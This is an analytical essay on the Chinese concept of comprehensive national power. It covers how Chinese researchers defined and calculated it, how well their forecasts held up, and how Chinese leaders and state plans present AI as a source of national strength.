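# Comprehensive national power and the place of AI in Chinese strategic thought

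## What is comprehensive national power, and why did China develop the idea?

Comprehensive national power (CNP; in Chinese 综合国力, *zonghe guoli*) is a Chinese concept for the total strength of a state. It combines the economy, science and technology, the armed forces, natural resources, politics, culture and diplomacy into a single quantity that researchers can estimate and compare between countries. Military and civilian researchers in China developed the idea in the 1980s. The Chinese Communist Party adopted it in the early 1990s as both a policy goal and a description of what states compete over. Chinese leaders, planners and officers still use the term, and now discuss artificial intelligence (AI) partly in terms of CNP.

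Readers who rely on English texts can easily miss the term because its translation varies. In *PRC Conceptions of Comprehensive National Power*, the first of four articles for the Jamestown Foundation's journal China Brief, Erik Quam (2025) found that official translators have used "overall strength", "overall national strength" and "composite national strength" for the same four Chinese characters. The English version of the report to the 1992 Party congress uses three different translations.

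### Definition and components

The most widely cited definition comes from Huang Shuofeng, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and a mathematician by training. Huang defined CNP as the "total strength", material and non-material, and the international influence that a sovereign state "wields for its survival and development". He divided this strength into seven components: politics, the economy, science and technology, defence, culture and education, diplomacy, and natural resources. The translation quoted here is from *Composite National Strength*, a glossary entry by the Center for Strategic Translation, an American group that translates and annotates Chinese political texts.

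In a 2006 book, Huang arranged the seven components in a hierarchy, which Quam reproduces. More than 30 variables at the bottom feed the components. The economy, technology, defence and resources form a "hard" branch, while politics, culture and education, and diplomacy form a "soft" one, and the two branches together make up CNP. The division is rough, since defence counts as hard but Huang's list for it includes troop morale and the public's attitude to defence alongside nuclear forces and bases, according to Golden (2011), in *China's Perception of Risk and the Concept of Comprehensive National Power*. The list for science and technology runs from the number of scientists and engineers to the speed of technical progress and its contribution to growth.

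CNP is "comprehensive" in that it covers how the components of a state's power affect one another, as well as the components themselves. Huang and colleagues drew this idea from cybernetics and systems engineering, the study of how the parts of a complex whole regulate one another. *Cybernetics and Comprehensive National Power* (Ford, Schurtz and Quam, 2025) recounts that Wu Chunqiu, a strategist at the PLA's Academy of Military Science (AMS), compared CNP to a human body whose organs depend on one another. On this view, a gain in technology matters partly because of its effects on the economy and defence, and a large surplus in one component does not simply make up for a failure in another. Huang added that such a system is non-linear, so a small change at the start can have very large effects later.

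Other Chinese scholars defined CNP differently. Shi Zuhui (1996), in *关于综合国力论的历史探索* ("A historical exploration of the theory of comprehensive national power"), named material, spiritual and coordinating power, and counted potential strength as well as strength already in use. The economist Hu Angang and the international relations scholar Men Honghua, whom Golden quotes, defined CNP by a country's ability to pursue strategic objectives through action abroad. A country rich in resources but badly led would score differently depending on which definition a researcher used.

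### Why the early 1980s

Mao Zedong had held that world war was unavoidable. In the early 1980s Deng Xiaoping, by then China's dominant leader, changed the Party's line, arguing that world war could probably be avoided. The American analyst Michael Pillsbury traced the consequences of this change in a chapter of *China debates the future security environment* (2000), which is available online as the Federation of American Scientists' *Geopolitical Power Calculations*. Deng saw a military stalemate between the United States and the Soviet Union, and growing strength among the countries that opposed war, including China. He argued that if China became moderately prosperous by the end of the century, the forces restraining war would grow considerably, and that after another thirty to fifty years of development war would be even harder to start.

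That argument made economic growth a strategic matter, so Chinese analysts needed a new measure of national strength. They could rank the superpowers by counting troops and warships, but those counts missed the kind of strength Deng wanted China to build. Deng therefore ordered a broader assessment of national strength, and Ford and colleagues describe nearly three decades of academic work that resulted.

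Part of that work was a study, under way in 1984, of China's defence strategy for the year 2000. Its researchers began with two Western formulas. Ray Cline, a former CIA official, had added scores for population and territory, the economy and the armed forces, then multiplied the total by a score for strategy and national will. Wilhelm Fucks, a West German professor (named as William Fuchs in Pillsbury's chapter), had built an equation from material factors.

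Huang rejected both Cline's and Fucks's approaches. Cline's equation had no term for science and technology, and it measured a country's power at one moment without showing how that power developed. Cline included soft factors, which Huang thought were not scored objectively or uniformly, while Fucks left them out. Pillsbury, drawing on Huang's account, reports that the Chinese researchers also disliked the idea of "power politics" they saw behind the Western work. But in 1996 Xi Runchang, another AMS researcher, used Cline's equation to forecast the world order and called its standards, including those for strategy and will, "relatively objective".

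The objection about technology fit Deng's programme best. Deng called science and technology the "primary productive force", where Marx had called them a productive force. A measure of power that left them out was of little use to a government trying to modernise through them. Huang's objection about soft factors is harder to defend, because Huang's own method relied on panels of specialists to score politics, culture and diplomacy.

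### Disputed origins

Accounts differ on who coined the term, when and where. Huang claimed to have put forward the concept in 1984, during the defence study. The Center for Strategic Translation says Huang presented it to colleagues at a 1985 conference on Soviet-American rivalry. Both may be right if a wider circle first heard of it at the conference.

Sources disagree about where Huang worked, but AMS is the better-supported answer. Quam writes that Huang led a team at the PLA's National Defense University until 2006, the year Huang died. Ford, Quam and a third author instead put Huang at AMS from the early 1980s until 2006, as do Golden and the Center for Strategic Translation. Pillsbury, who interviewed Huang for the book, also gives AMS. Some of the confusion may come from Wu Chunqiu, who worked at AMS but published an early article on defence strategy and CNP in the university's journal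 in 1986.

Accounts differ on where the idea came from. According to the Center for Strategic Translation, Huang came across the term "state power" while reading Western realists, who explain politics between states by their relative power, and introduced *zonghe guoli* as a translation. But Golden notes that many Chinese analysts regard CNP as China's most important contribution to international relations theory, and several have traced it to much older sources. Wu found its elements in Sunzi's *Art of War*, which tells commanders to weigh political, geographical and other factors before a battle. Shi went back to Guan Zhong, a minister of the seventh century BC, who is traditionally credited with arguing that plentiful grain makes a state rich, wealth makes its army strong, and a strong army brings victory and more territory. Huang also cited Marx, Engels, Lenin and Mao.

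These accounts of the concept's origins show that comparing states on many counts is an old habit in China. But they are poor evidence of where the modern concept came from, because they were written after the term was already in use. Pillsbury thought the appeals to the Marxist classics were strained, and took this as a sign of how much the idea mattered. Most likely, Chinese researchers started with Western vocabulary and equations, then reworked them using systems theory and gave technology a larger place.

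### The civilian researchers

Civilians were working on the same problem, often with different concerns. Zhu Qingfang, a sociologist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), assessed the country about forty years after the founding of the People's Republic, in *对我国国情国力的综合分析* ("A comprehensive analysis of our country's conditions and strength"). Zhu ranked China sixth in the world for CNP but only seventieth for social development, and listed scarce resources per head, pollution, uneven regional development and poor management among its problems. Zhu used CNP to argue for restraint in domestic planning, without reference to an enemy. Earlier plans had ignored what the country could bear, Zhu argued, and future ones should stay within its means.

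In the largest civilian study, a 1996 book, a team under Wang Songfen at CASS's Institute of World Economics and Politics compared 18 countries. The book defines CNP, in Pillsbury's translation, as the "organic sum of the different powers of a sovereign state" over a given period. The team used eight areas rather than Huang's seven components, splitting the economy into domestic and foreign activity and adding social development. It also reached very different conclusions from Huang's about China's prospects.

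### How the Party adopted the term

Deng's contribution was at first indirect. Pillsbury observed that two AMS authors credited Deng with the theory of CNP but never quoted him using the phrase. They and others had his remark that one must look at a country's power "comprehensively and from all sides", which the *People's Daily* printed in February 1990. Shi Zuhui (1999) built a set of indicators on this remark in *新中国的综合国力* ("The comprehensive national power of New China").

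The Party's general secretary, Jiang Zemin, used the full term in May 1991, when he told a national congress of scientists that international competition is ultimately "a competition of comprehensive national power", in Quam's translation. The Center for Strategic Translation says Deng was the first of the Party's "core leaders" to use the phrase, but its example is from 1992, after Jiang's speech.

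That example nonetheless had greater consequences. On a tour of southern China early in 1992, Deng was trying to revive market reforms against opponents who asked whether each measure was socialist or capitalist. Deng proposed judging measures by their results instead, asking whether each one helped the productive forces of a socialist society, increased the CNP of the socialist state, and raised living standards. The three questions went into the report of the 14th Party Congress that October and into the Party Charter, and they have reappeared in nearly every congress report since, according to *CNP Part II* (Quam, 2025).

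Jiang extended the term to foreign and military policy. In 1993, when introducing new strategic guidelines for the armed forces, he argued that a decade or several decades of rapid growth in secure conditions would increase China's economic, military and comprehensive power and so make the country safer. That same year, he told economic officials that rivalry between countries was a contest of CNP, which rested on economic, scientific and technical strength. Military power remained part of this scheme, but economic growth was to come first and then fund the rest.

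### The lesson of the Soviet collapse

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 became the standard case for CNP theorists. Huang blamed it on a failure to coordinate the elements of national power. In Huang's account, military competition brought on an economic crisis, technological innovation stalled, and political turmoil followed. In a 1996 book, Huang compared the Soviet Union to the dinosaurs, which had prospered and then could not adapt. Wu also cited the collapse as a policy failure in the competition for CNP.

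The argument fits the theory well, but Ford and colleagues say Chinese leaders added it only after the Soviet collapse in 1991. Huang's own scores for 1989 had ranked the Soviet Union second in the world. Still, the argument gave "balance" a practical meaning, which is that a state that puts too much into its army, or any other single component, may weaken the base that supports it, and the government must notice this in time. In *CNP Part IV* (2026), Quam extends this reasoning, suggesting that foreign export controls could push China into overspending on science and technology at the expense of everything else.

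### A working measure or a slogan?

Observers disagree about how seriously the Chinese state takes the measurement of CNP today. Quam thinks that it still calculates CNP and uses the results. The best evidence is that the National Bureau of Statistics began a project in 2013 to evaluate the CNP of the world's major countries, and in 2014 a deputy director told staff to make the calculation a leading product of its research department. Statisticians were already interested in 2000, when a journal on the bureau's website published *中国与西方七国综合国力最新比较*, a comparison of the CNP of China and seven Western countries. Quam also points out that the official explanations of the seven national development strategies in the Party Charter, which range from education to military-civil fusion, repeatedly refer to CNP.

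China Brief's *CNP Part III*, the third article in Quam's series, also links China's changed approach to the international system with its rise to second place in CNP. Ford and colleagues date the underlying assessments to between 2008 and 2012 and connect them with a harder line in the South China Sea. The timing suggests a connection, but not every assessment ranked China second. The table that Golden reprints from CASS's yearbook for 2010 still had China seventh, so an official who believed that China was second must have relied on another ranking or on the size of its economy.

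The Center for Strategic Translation, by contrast, writes that when Party leaders use the term, CNP is "not a precise measure but a vague policy aim". It says speakers can attach the term to development planning, security, technology or almost anything else that might advance national rejuvenation, the Party's long-term aim of restoring China to the first rank of nations. Its main example is Deng's 1992 test, in which he named no figure or method. The Center adds that analysts have never agreed on which factors to include or how much each should count, so even careful rankings depend on the individual researcher's judgment.

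Some of Quam's own material supports this second reading. In January 2023 the director of the statistics bureau announced that CNP had "reached a new level" and cited growth in output per head, an ordinary economic statistic. Public debate about methods faded after about 2010. Quam infers that the government had settled on a formula and kept it secret, but a loss of interest could also explain the change. Ford and colleagues believe that CNP guides the allocation of resources, but they doubt that experts in an authoritarian system can freely give their own leadership a low score for politics. They argue that rough figures may still be good enough for following broad trends.

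The two readings partly describe different people. Statisticians and researchers have calculated CNP, and there is good evidence that a state agency took on the task, but leaders giving speeches mostly have not calculated it. The weak point in Quam's case is the link between the calculations and leaders' decisions. Quam acknowledged in 2026 that the literature suggests comparative CNP changes policy, "but how that happens is less clear", and that officials who invoke the term may be using it as a code word to justify requests for resources.

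## How is it calculated, and how good were the forecasts?

Chinese researchers have calculated CNP in two main ways. A civilian team at CASS added up weighted scores for each component, while Huang Shuofeng multiplied hard and soft factors together. Both published forecasts in the 1990s, and their forecasts for China differed widely.

### The CASS index

The CASS team under Wang Songfen scored 18 countries on 64 indicators for 1970, 1980 and 1990. Most were ordinary statistics, such as steel output, gold reserves, nuclear warheads and telephones per 100 people. According to Pillsbury, the team made these figures comparable by giving the leading country on each indicator 100 points and scoring the others relative to it. Where a low figure is better, as with people per doctor, the country with the lowest figure received 100.

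Statistics could not cover everything, so the team also used a questionnaire and a neural network model. To rate how well governments regulate and control their countries, it put nine questions to specialists at a 1994 conference and analysed 59 sets of answers. The model rated diplomacy from ten inputs, ranging from population and territory to ideology and image. The questionnaire made up 60 per cent of the government component, and the model's output made up all of the diplomacy component. Together, the questionnaire and the model accounted for nearly 13 per cent of the final index's weight.

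Adding up the results without weights ranked Canada and Australia too high, because they have large resources and few people. Natural resources also had fourteen indicators, while foreign economic activity had only two. Quam reprints a ranking under Wang's name that puts Canada third and Australia seventh in 1990. It probably comes from this stage. Once the team had weighted each component, Canada was eighth and Australia tenth.

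| Component | Weight for 1990 | Weight in forecasts | China, 1990 | United States, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural resources | 0.08 | 0.06 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Domestic economy | 0.28 | 0.28 | 7.5 | 24.3 |
| Foreign economic activity | 0.13 | 0.13 | 2.2 | 12.8 |
| Science and technology | 0.15 | 0.17 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| Social development | 0.10 | 0.12 | 2.0 | 7.8 |
| Military | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
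| Government regulation and control | 0.08 | 0.07 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Foreign affairs | 0.08 | 0.07 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Total CNP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 32.3 | 79.1 |

The highest possible score for a component is 100 times its weight, so a country that led on every technology indicator would get 15 points for technology. The component scores add up to slightly more or less than the totals, presumably because of rounding. For its forecasts, the team raised the weight of technology to 0.17 and social development to 0.12, because it expected science, education and communications to matter more. It lowered the weights of natural resources, government and diplomacy to compensate.

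The technology scores look doubtful. Research spending as a share of GDP and the number of scientists and engineers each make up 30 per cent of the score, and the shares of machinery and of high-technology goods in exports make up 20 per cent each. On this basis the Soviet Union scored 10.3 in 1990, ahead of the United States at 8.8 and behind only Japan at 11.9. Yet when the Soviet Union collapsed the following year, it was far behind the United States in computing. These indicators measure the resources a country puts into technology and the make-up of its exports better than the quality of its technology.

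### What a lead in technology is worth

A hypothetical calculation, which appears in none of these studies, shows how much technology can affect the total in an index of this kind. If China had led the world on all four technology indicators in 1990, its technology score would have risen from 4.5 to 15, and its total from 32.3 to 42.8. China would then have been about level with Britain, at 42.7, but still only a little above half the American score.

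If China had instead adopted a technology that raised every component of its score by 30 per cent, its total would have been 42.0, which is almost the same. That assumption is generous, because technology cannot do much about territory or mineral reserves. If natural resources, government and diplomacy had not changed, the other five components would have had to rise by about 56 per cent to add the same 10.5 points.

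In an additive index, technology can directly contribute no more than its own weight. Any larger effect has to come through the economy, trade, the armed forces and social development. The same limit would apply to AI, which has no indicator of its own among the 64.

The scores are also relative to the leading country, so the example assumes that the leaders do not improve. If a technology raised every country's output by 30 per cent, no score would change. A country gains CNP on this measure only by using a technology sooner or better than others.

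### Huang's equations

Huang started from the general idea that CNP is the output of many components, all of which change over time. An equation with every component in it would have been unmanageable, so Huang reduced them to three large variables:

Yₜ = Kₜ × (Hₜ)ᵃ × (Sₜ)ᵇ

- Yₜ is a country's CNP in year t.
- Hₜ stands for the hard factors, such as the economy and defence.
- Sₜ stands for the soft factors, such as politics and culture.
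- Kₜ is a coordination coefficient, which reflects how well the leadership organises, manages and decides.
- The exponents a and b set how strongly CNP responds to hard and soft factors. They depend on whether the country is developed or developing, and on whether it is stable or in turmoil.

Huang thought the exponents could only be estimated roughly, using fuzzy mathematics. Huang also presented the equation as an application of Newton's law of force, with hard power as mass and soft power as acceleration. The equation is closer in form to the production functions economists use to relate a country's output to its capital and labour.

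Huang scored the hard factors by setting each American figure at 100 and scaling the other countries' figures to it. Specialists rated the soft factors. Further equations supplied inputs such as a country's military capital, which is the previous year's stock minus depreciation plus new investment. New investment is calculated as a share of gross national product. By 2006 the model had 30 of these sub-equations and more than 150 indices, according to Quam.

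Another equation, a non-linear differential one, describes how CNP grows. It contains a country's current power, its yearly growth rate and a ceiling, M, the greatest value that international, domestic and natural conditions permit. Logistic equations contain these terms, so Huang's is probably logistic, which would mean that growth slows as power approaches M.

Multiplying the factors changes the effect of technology on CNP. If both exponents are 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, a 30 per cent rise in hard power raises CNP by 14 per cent. A 30 per cent rise in hard power, soft power and coordination together raises it by 69 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the CASS index. Weakness in one factor also has a larger effect. Halving the coordination coefficient halves a country's CNP, however large its economy or army. Under the CASS weights, even a zero for government lowers the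 score by at most 8 points out of 100.

This form fits Huang's explanation of the Soviet collapse. But it makes the result most sensitive to coordination, the hardest of the three variables to measure. It also did not predict the collapse. Huang's first book forecast that the Soviet score would rise from 65 per cent of the American score in 1989 to 79 per cent in 2000.

### Testing the forecasts

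CASS published forecasts up to 2010 and Huang up to 2000. Interviewees in Beijing told Pillsbury that researchers avoided projecting beyond 2010 because the results might support the idea of a "China threat". Pillsbury therefore calculated the 2020 figures himself by extending the trends in each study.

CASS also used a different scale for its forecasts. On that scale China scored 94 in 1990 and the United States 279, instead of the 32.3 and 79.1 in the table above. The ratio between the two countries differs, so a single multiplier can't convert one scale into the other.

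On the forecast scale, CASS expected the United States to fall to 213 points by 2010 while Japan rose to 206 and China to 110. Pillsbury's extension to 2020 puts Japan first with 228, the United States second with 192 and China seventh with 118, just behind South Korea. Huang put China's CNP growth at 5.8 per cent a year and America's at 2.7 per cent. At those rates, China would draw level with the United States in 2021 and be ahead in 2022.

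Nobody can observe CNP directly, so the only available check is another index. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published its Asia Power Index since 2018. The institute's *China* (2026) ranks China second, with 73.6 points. The United States is first with 78.9, and India (40.5), Japan (38.6) and Russia (32.2) are far behind, according to *澳智库：中美综合实力差距缩至2018年以来最小* (2026) ("Australian think tank: gap in overall strength between China and the US at its smallest since 2018"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The next table gives each country's score as a percentage of the American one.

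| Country | CASS, extended to 2020 | Huang, extended to 2020 | Lowy Institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| China | 61 | 97 | 93 |
| Japan | 119 | 73 | 49 |
| Germany | 85 | 77 | not included |
| India | 30 | 57 | 51 |
| Russia | 56 | no score | 41 |

The comparison is rough because Lowy's index covers power in Asia, where China is stronger than in Europe or Latin America, and its points do not measure the same thing as either Chinese scale. But the CASS projection was so wrong about both Japan and China that these differences cannot explain the errors.

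The team expected China's economy to grow by 8 per cent a year from 2001 to 2010 and become the fourth largest in the world. But it predicted that China would rank eighth for CNP in 2010, probably because many of its indicators are figures per person, which were very low in China. It also expected Japan's economy to grow by 2.8 per cent a year in that decade, slightly faster than America's, but it stagnated.

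Huang's figures came much closer on China, but not on how power was distributed among countries. They implied several powers of similar size, with Germany and Japan at about three quarters of the American level in 2020 and still catching up. The Lowy index shows two leading powers and a long gap before the third. Some of the accuracy on China may be luck, because the extension assumes three decades of steady growth at one rate, while in Huang's own theory growth depends on a ceiling.

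One of the better forecasts was made without an equation. In 1996 Yan Xuetong, of the state research body China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), wrote that China would probably be second only to the United States by the 2020s.

### China in second place, or seventh

Chinese researchers have disagreed almost as much about the present as about the future. Hu and Men (2004), in *The Rising of Modern China*, used a simple additive formula:

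NP = Σ (aᵢ × Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is a country's share of the world total of one kind of resource, and aᵢ is the weight of that resource. There are eight kinds, built from 23 indicators. Economic resources have a weight of 0.2, as does the combined category of knowledge and technology, and the other six have 0.1 each. For 1998, the formula gave the United States 22.79 per cent of the world's CNP, China 7.78 per cent and Japan 7.75 per cent, which put China second. But Huang and CICIR both put China seventh in the rankings Quam lists for that year.

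Two of Hu and Men's choices explain much of China's high position. They measured GDP at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. According to the CASS book, China's economy in 1990 was the world's second-largest by purchasing power, at over $2 trillion, but only the tenth-largest at official exchange rates, at about $369 billion. Hu and Men also measured human capital by multiplying the working-age population by its average years of schooling, which gave China 24 per cent of the world total. Human capital supplied almost a third of China's final score, while knowledge and technology supplied less than 5 per cent.

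China's lead over Japan was also so small that Japan would have ranked second if Hu and Men had moved 1% of the total weight from human capital to technology.

Yan had treated population in the opposite way. His 1996 index took about 200 million people as the ideal for a great nation, so it counted China's size against it. Partly for that reason, China scored 0.3 for manpower, while the United States scored 1. China came third overall, behind Russia, but a full score for manpower would have put it second.

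Hu later claimed that China had overtaken the United States in CNP, which led to a public dispute in 2018. His method makes such a result easier to reach because it gives so much weight to population and purchasing power. China's narrow margin over Japan in 1998 also raises the question of whether such a claim would hold if the weights changed slightly.

### Official calculations and a forecast for 2049

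The National Bureau of Statistics could in principle have settled on one method. According to Quam, the model in its 2013 project used components similar to Huang's. But without a published formula, outsiders cannot check the bureau's weights or compare any forecasts with what happened.

A more recent formula comes from Yi Changliang, who heads the editorial board of a journal run by China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. The introduction to the Center for Strategic Translation's *China's Composite National Strength in 2049*, a partial translation of Yi's 2020 book, explains the formula. Yi adds together economic, military and technological strength, with technology divided into basic and applied science. He reduces this sum for countries that face internal turmoil and other risks, then multiplies it by soft power and by "smart power", meaning strategic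 competence. Soft power counts for more in more democratic countries, because Yi assumes other countries will view them more favourably.

Yi gave China 43.08 points in 2010 and the United States 200.00. He expected China to reach 239.96 and the United States 432.95 by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic and the Party's target date for national rejuvenation. China would thus rise from about a fifth of the American level to just over half.

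This forecast assumes that China will keep imitating foreign technology. The Center for Strategic Translation reads it as a warning, because Yi used it to argue for reforms to universities, state firms and research funding. The Center's editors also think the calculations have "only questionable scientific validity". The precision is certainly false, since nobody can know a country's strategic competence to two decimal places three decades ahead.

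### Weights and judgement

Most attempts to measure national power lack a sound basis for weighting its components. Höhn (2011), in *Geopolitics and the Measurement of National Power*, collected 69 formulas from several countries, the earliest from 1741, and found that 73 per cent used arbitrary weights. Another 17 per cent relied entirely on mathematical or statistical procedures for their weights, and 10 per cent used surveys of how people perceive power. Statistical methods remove some of the author's discretion, but they cannot establish how much a university adds to national power compared with an aircraft carrier.

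The rankings can also be unstable. Quam lists two by Li Shenming and Wang Yizhou in which Britain falls from second place in 2006 to eighth in 2010, while Japan rises from seventh to second. Nothing that happened to either country in those four years could explain this. A change of method is more likely, especially since the editor-in-chief of CASS's yearbook admitted in 2006 that disagreements over the calculation had led it to bring in an outside team.

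Lowy is more open about its choices. Its experts set the weights at 17.5 per cent each for economic and military capability, 15 per cent for economic relationships and 10 per cent for each of the other five measures. Readers can change the weights online. The Lowy Institute's *What is Power?* reports a sensitivity analysis in which the data affected the rankings more than the weights did.

The Lowy index relies on judgement for some of its data as well as for its weights. America's score for diplomatic influence fell by 6 points in 2026, partly because the experts whom Lowy surveyed thought less of President Trump's leadership, as Marston and Sato (2026) explain in *United States stumbles*. Diplomatic influence has a weight of 10 per cent, so this fall accounts for 0.6 of the 1.5 points that the United States lost overall. China's overall score fell by only 0.1, so the gap between the two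 countries narrowed to 5.3 points, the smallest on record.

The American lead in the Lowy index still depends much less on the choice of weights than China's lead over Japan does in Hu and Men's index. The United States is 15.3 points ahead of China on military capability and 21.7 behind on diplomatic influence. If only those two weights changed, about 14 percentage points would have to move from military capability to diplomatic influence to put China first. A smaller change would probably be enough if the weight came from defence networks, where China is weakest.

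Indices like these are more useful for showing large gaps and long trends than for close rankings. CASS, Huang, Yan, Hu and Men, and Yi all used different components and weights, and all ranked the United States first in their latest data. They ranked China second, third or ninth, and the result depended heavily on how each counted people, prices and technology.

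## How do Chinese leaders and state plans connect AI to national power?

Chinese leaders and planners argue that AI adds to CNP, but they give no figure for how much. They say that national rejuvenation depends on how China does in the competition for CNP, and that technology is central to CNP. They also argue that AI leads the current technological revolution, so a country that takes an early lead in AI will rise in the world. No single official text makes the whole argument, and some parts have firmer support than others.

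### Who has said what

Quam reports that Huang Shuofeng wrote in 2006 that the ultimate goal of building comprehensive national power (CNP) was national rejuvenation. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary since 2012, usually connects CNP to rejuvenation through talent. In 2023 he told the Politburo, the Party's leading body, that competition for talent had become the core of competition in CNP, and that education was the key to rejuvenation.

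Xi took a similar line in 2021 without mentioning CNP. That May he told scientists that global competition is ultimately over talent and education, according to the news site 环球网 (Huanqiu). Jiang Zemin had said in 1991 that such competition was ultimately over CNP. In September 2021 Xi described talent as a strategic resource for reviving the nation and winning the initiative internationally, according to Xinhua's report on the central conference on talent (2021). None of these statements presents CNP as the deciding factor in rejuvenation, though Xi clearly thinks both depend on skilled people.

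Xi has been more direct about technology. In 2013 he called scientific and technological innovation the "strategic support" for productivity and CNP. In remarks published in 2016, he said that fierce global competition for CNP left China no choice but to innovate independently.

Gao Wen, a computer scientist who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, made the fullest version of the argument in the *People's Daily* on 24 February 2025. The article appeared in English as *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. Gao called technological strength the core element in measuring a country's CNP, which the translation renders as "overall power", and described AI as a "strategic high ground in great power competition". He wrote that whoever takes the lead in AI will gain more "discourse power", meaning influence over what other countries discuss and which rules they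 accept.

Gao wrote the article to explain Xi's thinking, so it is a good guide to the official line but weak evidence that the line is right. His laboratory, a partner of the technology company Huawei, also stands to gain if the state gives AI priority. His claim gives technology more importance than the indices do, since CASS gave it only 15 to 17 per cent of the total weight. In this passage, leading in AI brings influence, which is less than ranking first in CNP.

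Gao went further on "strong AI", meaning systems with broad, human-like abilities. He wrote that whoever achieves that breakthrough first will hold the leading role in future development. None of the other official or semi-official texts here comes as close to treating AI as decisive, and Gao was writing about a technology he thought was still to come.

### The 2017 AI plan

China's State Council, its cabinet, connected AI to CNP in the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). In the plan's guiding principles, the council sets out to raise "social productivity, comprehensive national power [综合国力] and national competitiveness" and so support national rejuvenation. The council did not explain how AI would raise CNP, and none of the plan's targets mentions CNP.

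The council called AI a "strategic technology" that will lead the future, and a new focus of international competition. It said the main developed countries were already using AI to strengthen their competitiveness and security, and it wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage". It also acknowledged that although China ranked second in the world for scientific papers and invention patents, the country had few major original results and lagged well behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

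The plan has three stages:

| Year | Aim for AI technology and its use | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Lead the world overall | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

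By 2030 China should also become 世界主要人工智能创新中心. Chinese has no articles, so the phrase can mean either "a major" or "the main" world centre of AI innovation, and the English translator's choice affects how ambitious the goal sounds.

The planners seem to have expected most of the gains to come outside the AI industry itself, since their 2030 target for related industries was ten times as large. The council also wanted AI in farming, hospitals, courts, city management and defence. It expected AI to detect changes in the public's thinking and mood, and called AI's role in keeping society stable irreplaceable. In CNP terms, AI would thus raise the technology score and also strengthen the economy, the armed forces and the state's control at home.

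### The Politburo sessions of 2018 and 2025

The Politburo regularly holds sessions where an expert lectures on a single subject and Xi then gives a speech. Two have been on AI, and Gao lectured at the first, in October 2018. In the official summary, available in English as *Translation* (2018) from DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, Xi calls AI an "important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technological competition. He compared it to the lead goose of a flock, because progress in AI pulls other industries along. He also urged scientists to enter the "no man's land" at the frontier and wanted China to keep core technologies in its own hands.

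At the second session, in April 2025, Xi was more specific about self-reliance, naming high-end chips and foundational software as the technologies to master, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

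Several specialists compared the two sessions in DigiChina's *Forum*. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was struck mainly by how little had changed. Xi had already spoken in 2018 about applications, home-grown technology and keeping AI controllable. The 2025 summary still had nothing about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, although they had transformed the field since 2018.

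The changes were mostly in emphasis. The United States and its allies had restricted exports of advanced chips to China for more than two years, which explains why Xi singled chips out. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, noted that Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented". The summary also had a whole paragraph on safety, where such documents usually have a sentence or two. But Xi did not name a specific risk.

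Neither summary contains the phrase "comprehensive national power". Competition is only part of what Xi has said about AI. Yang Xiujun (2024), in *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略* ("The logic, core content and practice of Xi Jinping's important statements on AI"), sorted Xi's statements under four headings: strategic opportunity, technology's power to improve other fields, ethics, and people's livelihoods.

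### Did Xi call AI decisive?

In 2025, Xi urged the Politburo to 占领先机, according to Xinhua's Chinese summary. The phrase means taking an early opportunity or getting ahead of others. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, quotes it as "seize the decisive opportunity", which could easily lead English readers to think that Xi called the opportunity decisive. CSET's translators wrote "seize this critical moment", and Johnson himself elsewhere translates the phrase as "gaining the upper hand".

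In the same sentence, Xi said that to get ahead in AI, China must achieve breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. He did not claim that a lead in AI would determine which country is most powerful.

Two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai have gone further than Xi, though their claims are not state policy. Wang Xingfu (2025), in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technological breakthroughs and reflections on risk in the AI era"), borrowed an image from Marx and called AI the "ether" of the age, which determines the weight of everything in it, including power within and between states. Cai Cuihong (2025), in *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides trap'?"), called data and computing power a key variable in the competition for CNP.

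### "AI Plus" and the five-year plan

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to apply AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The council expects AI to bring a "revolutionary leap in productive forces", in Johnson's translation. The phrase recalls Deng Xiaoping's description of science and technology as the primary productive force. The council also wants companies to organise themselves around AI from the start and to sell the services of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

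The Party then included "AI Plus" in its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The recommendations, quoted in an article on 环球网, call for China to seize the "high ground" in the industrial application of AI. The focus on application is a small but telling change from 2018, when Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told national legislators that AI itself was the new high ground in strategic competition. His lecture was translated as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

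The five-year plan is also a step towards 2035, when the Party expects to have basically modernised the country. An official text printed in 湖南日报 (2021), the Hunan provincial newspaper, promises a large rise in "economic strength, technological strength and comprehensive national power" by then, along with breakthroughs in core technologies. Researchers would find that list odd because they count the economy and technology as components of CNP. The list reads more like a general promise of strength than a target meant to be measured.

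### Inventing AI or spreading it

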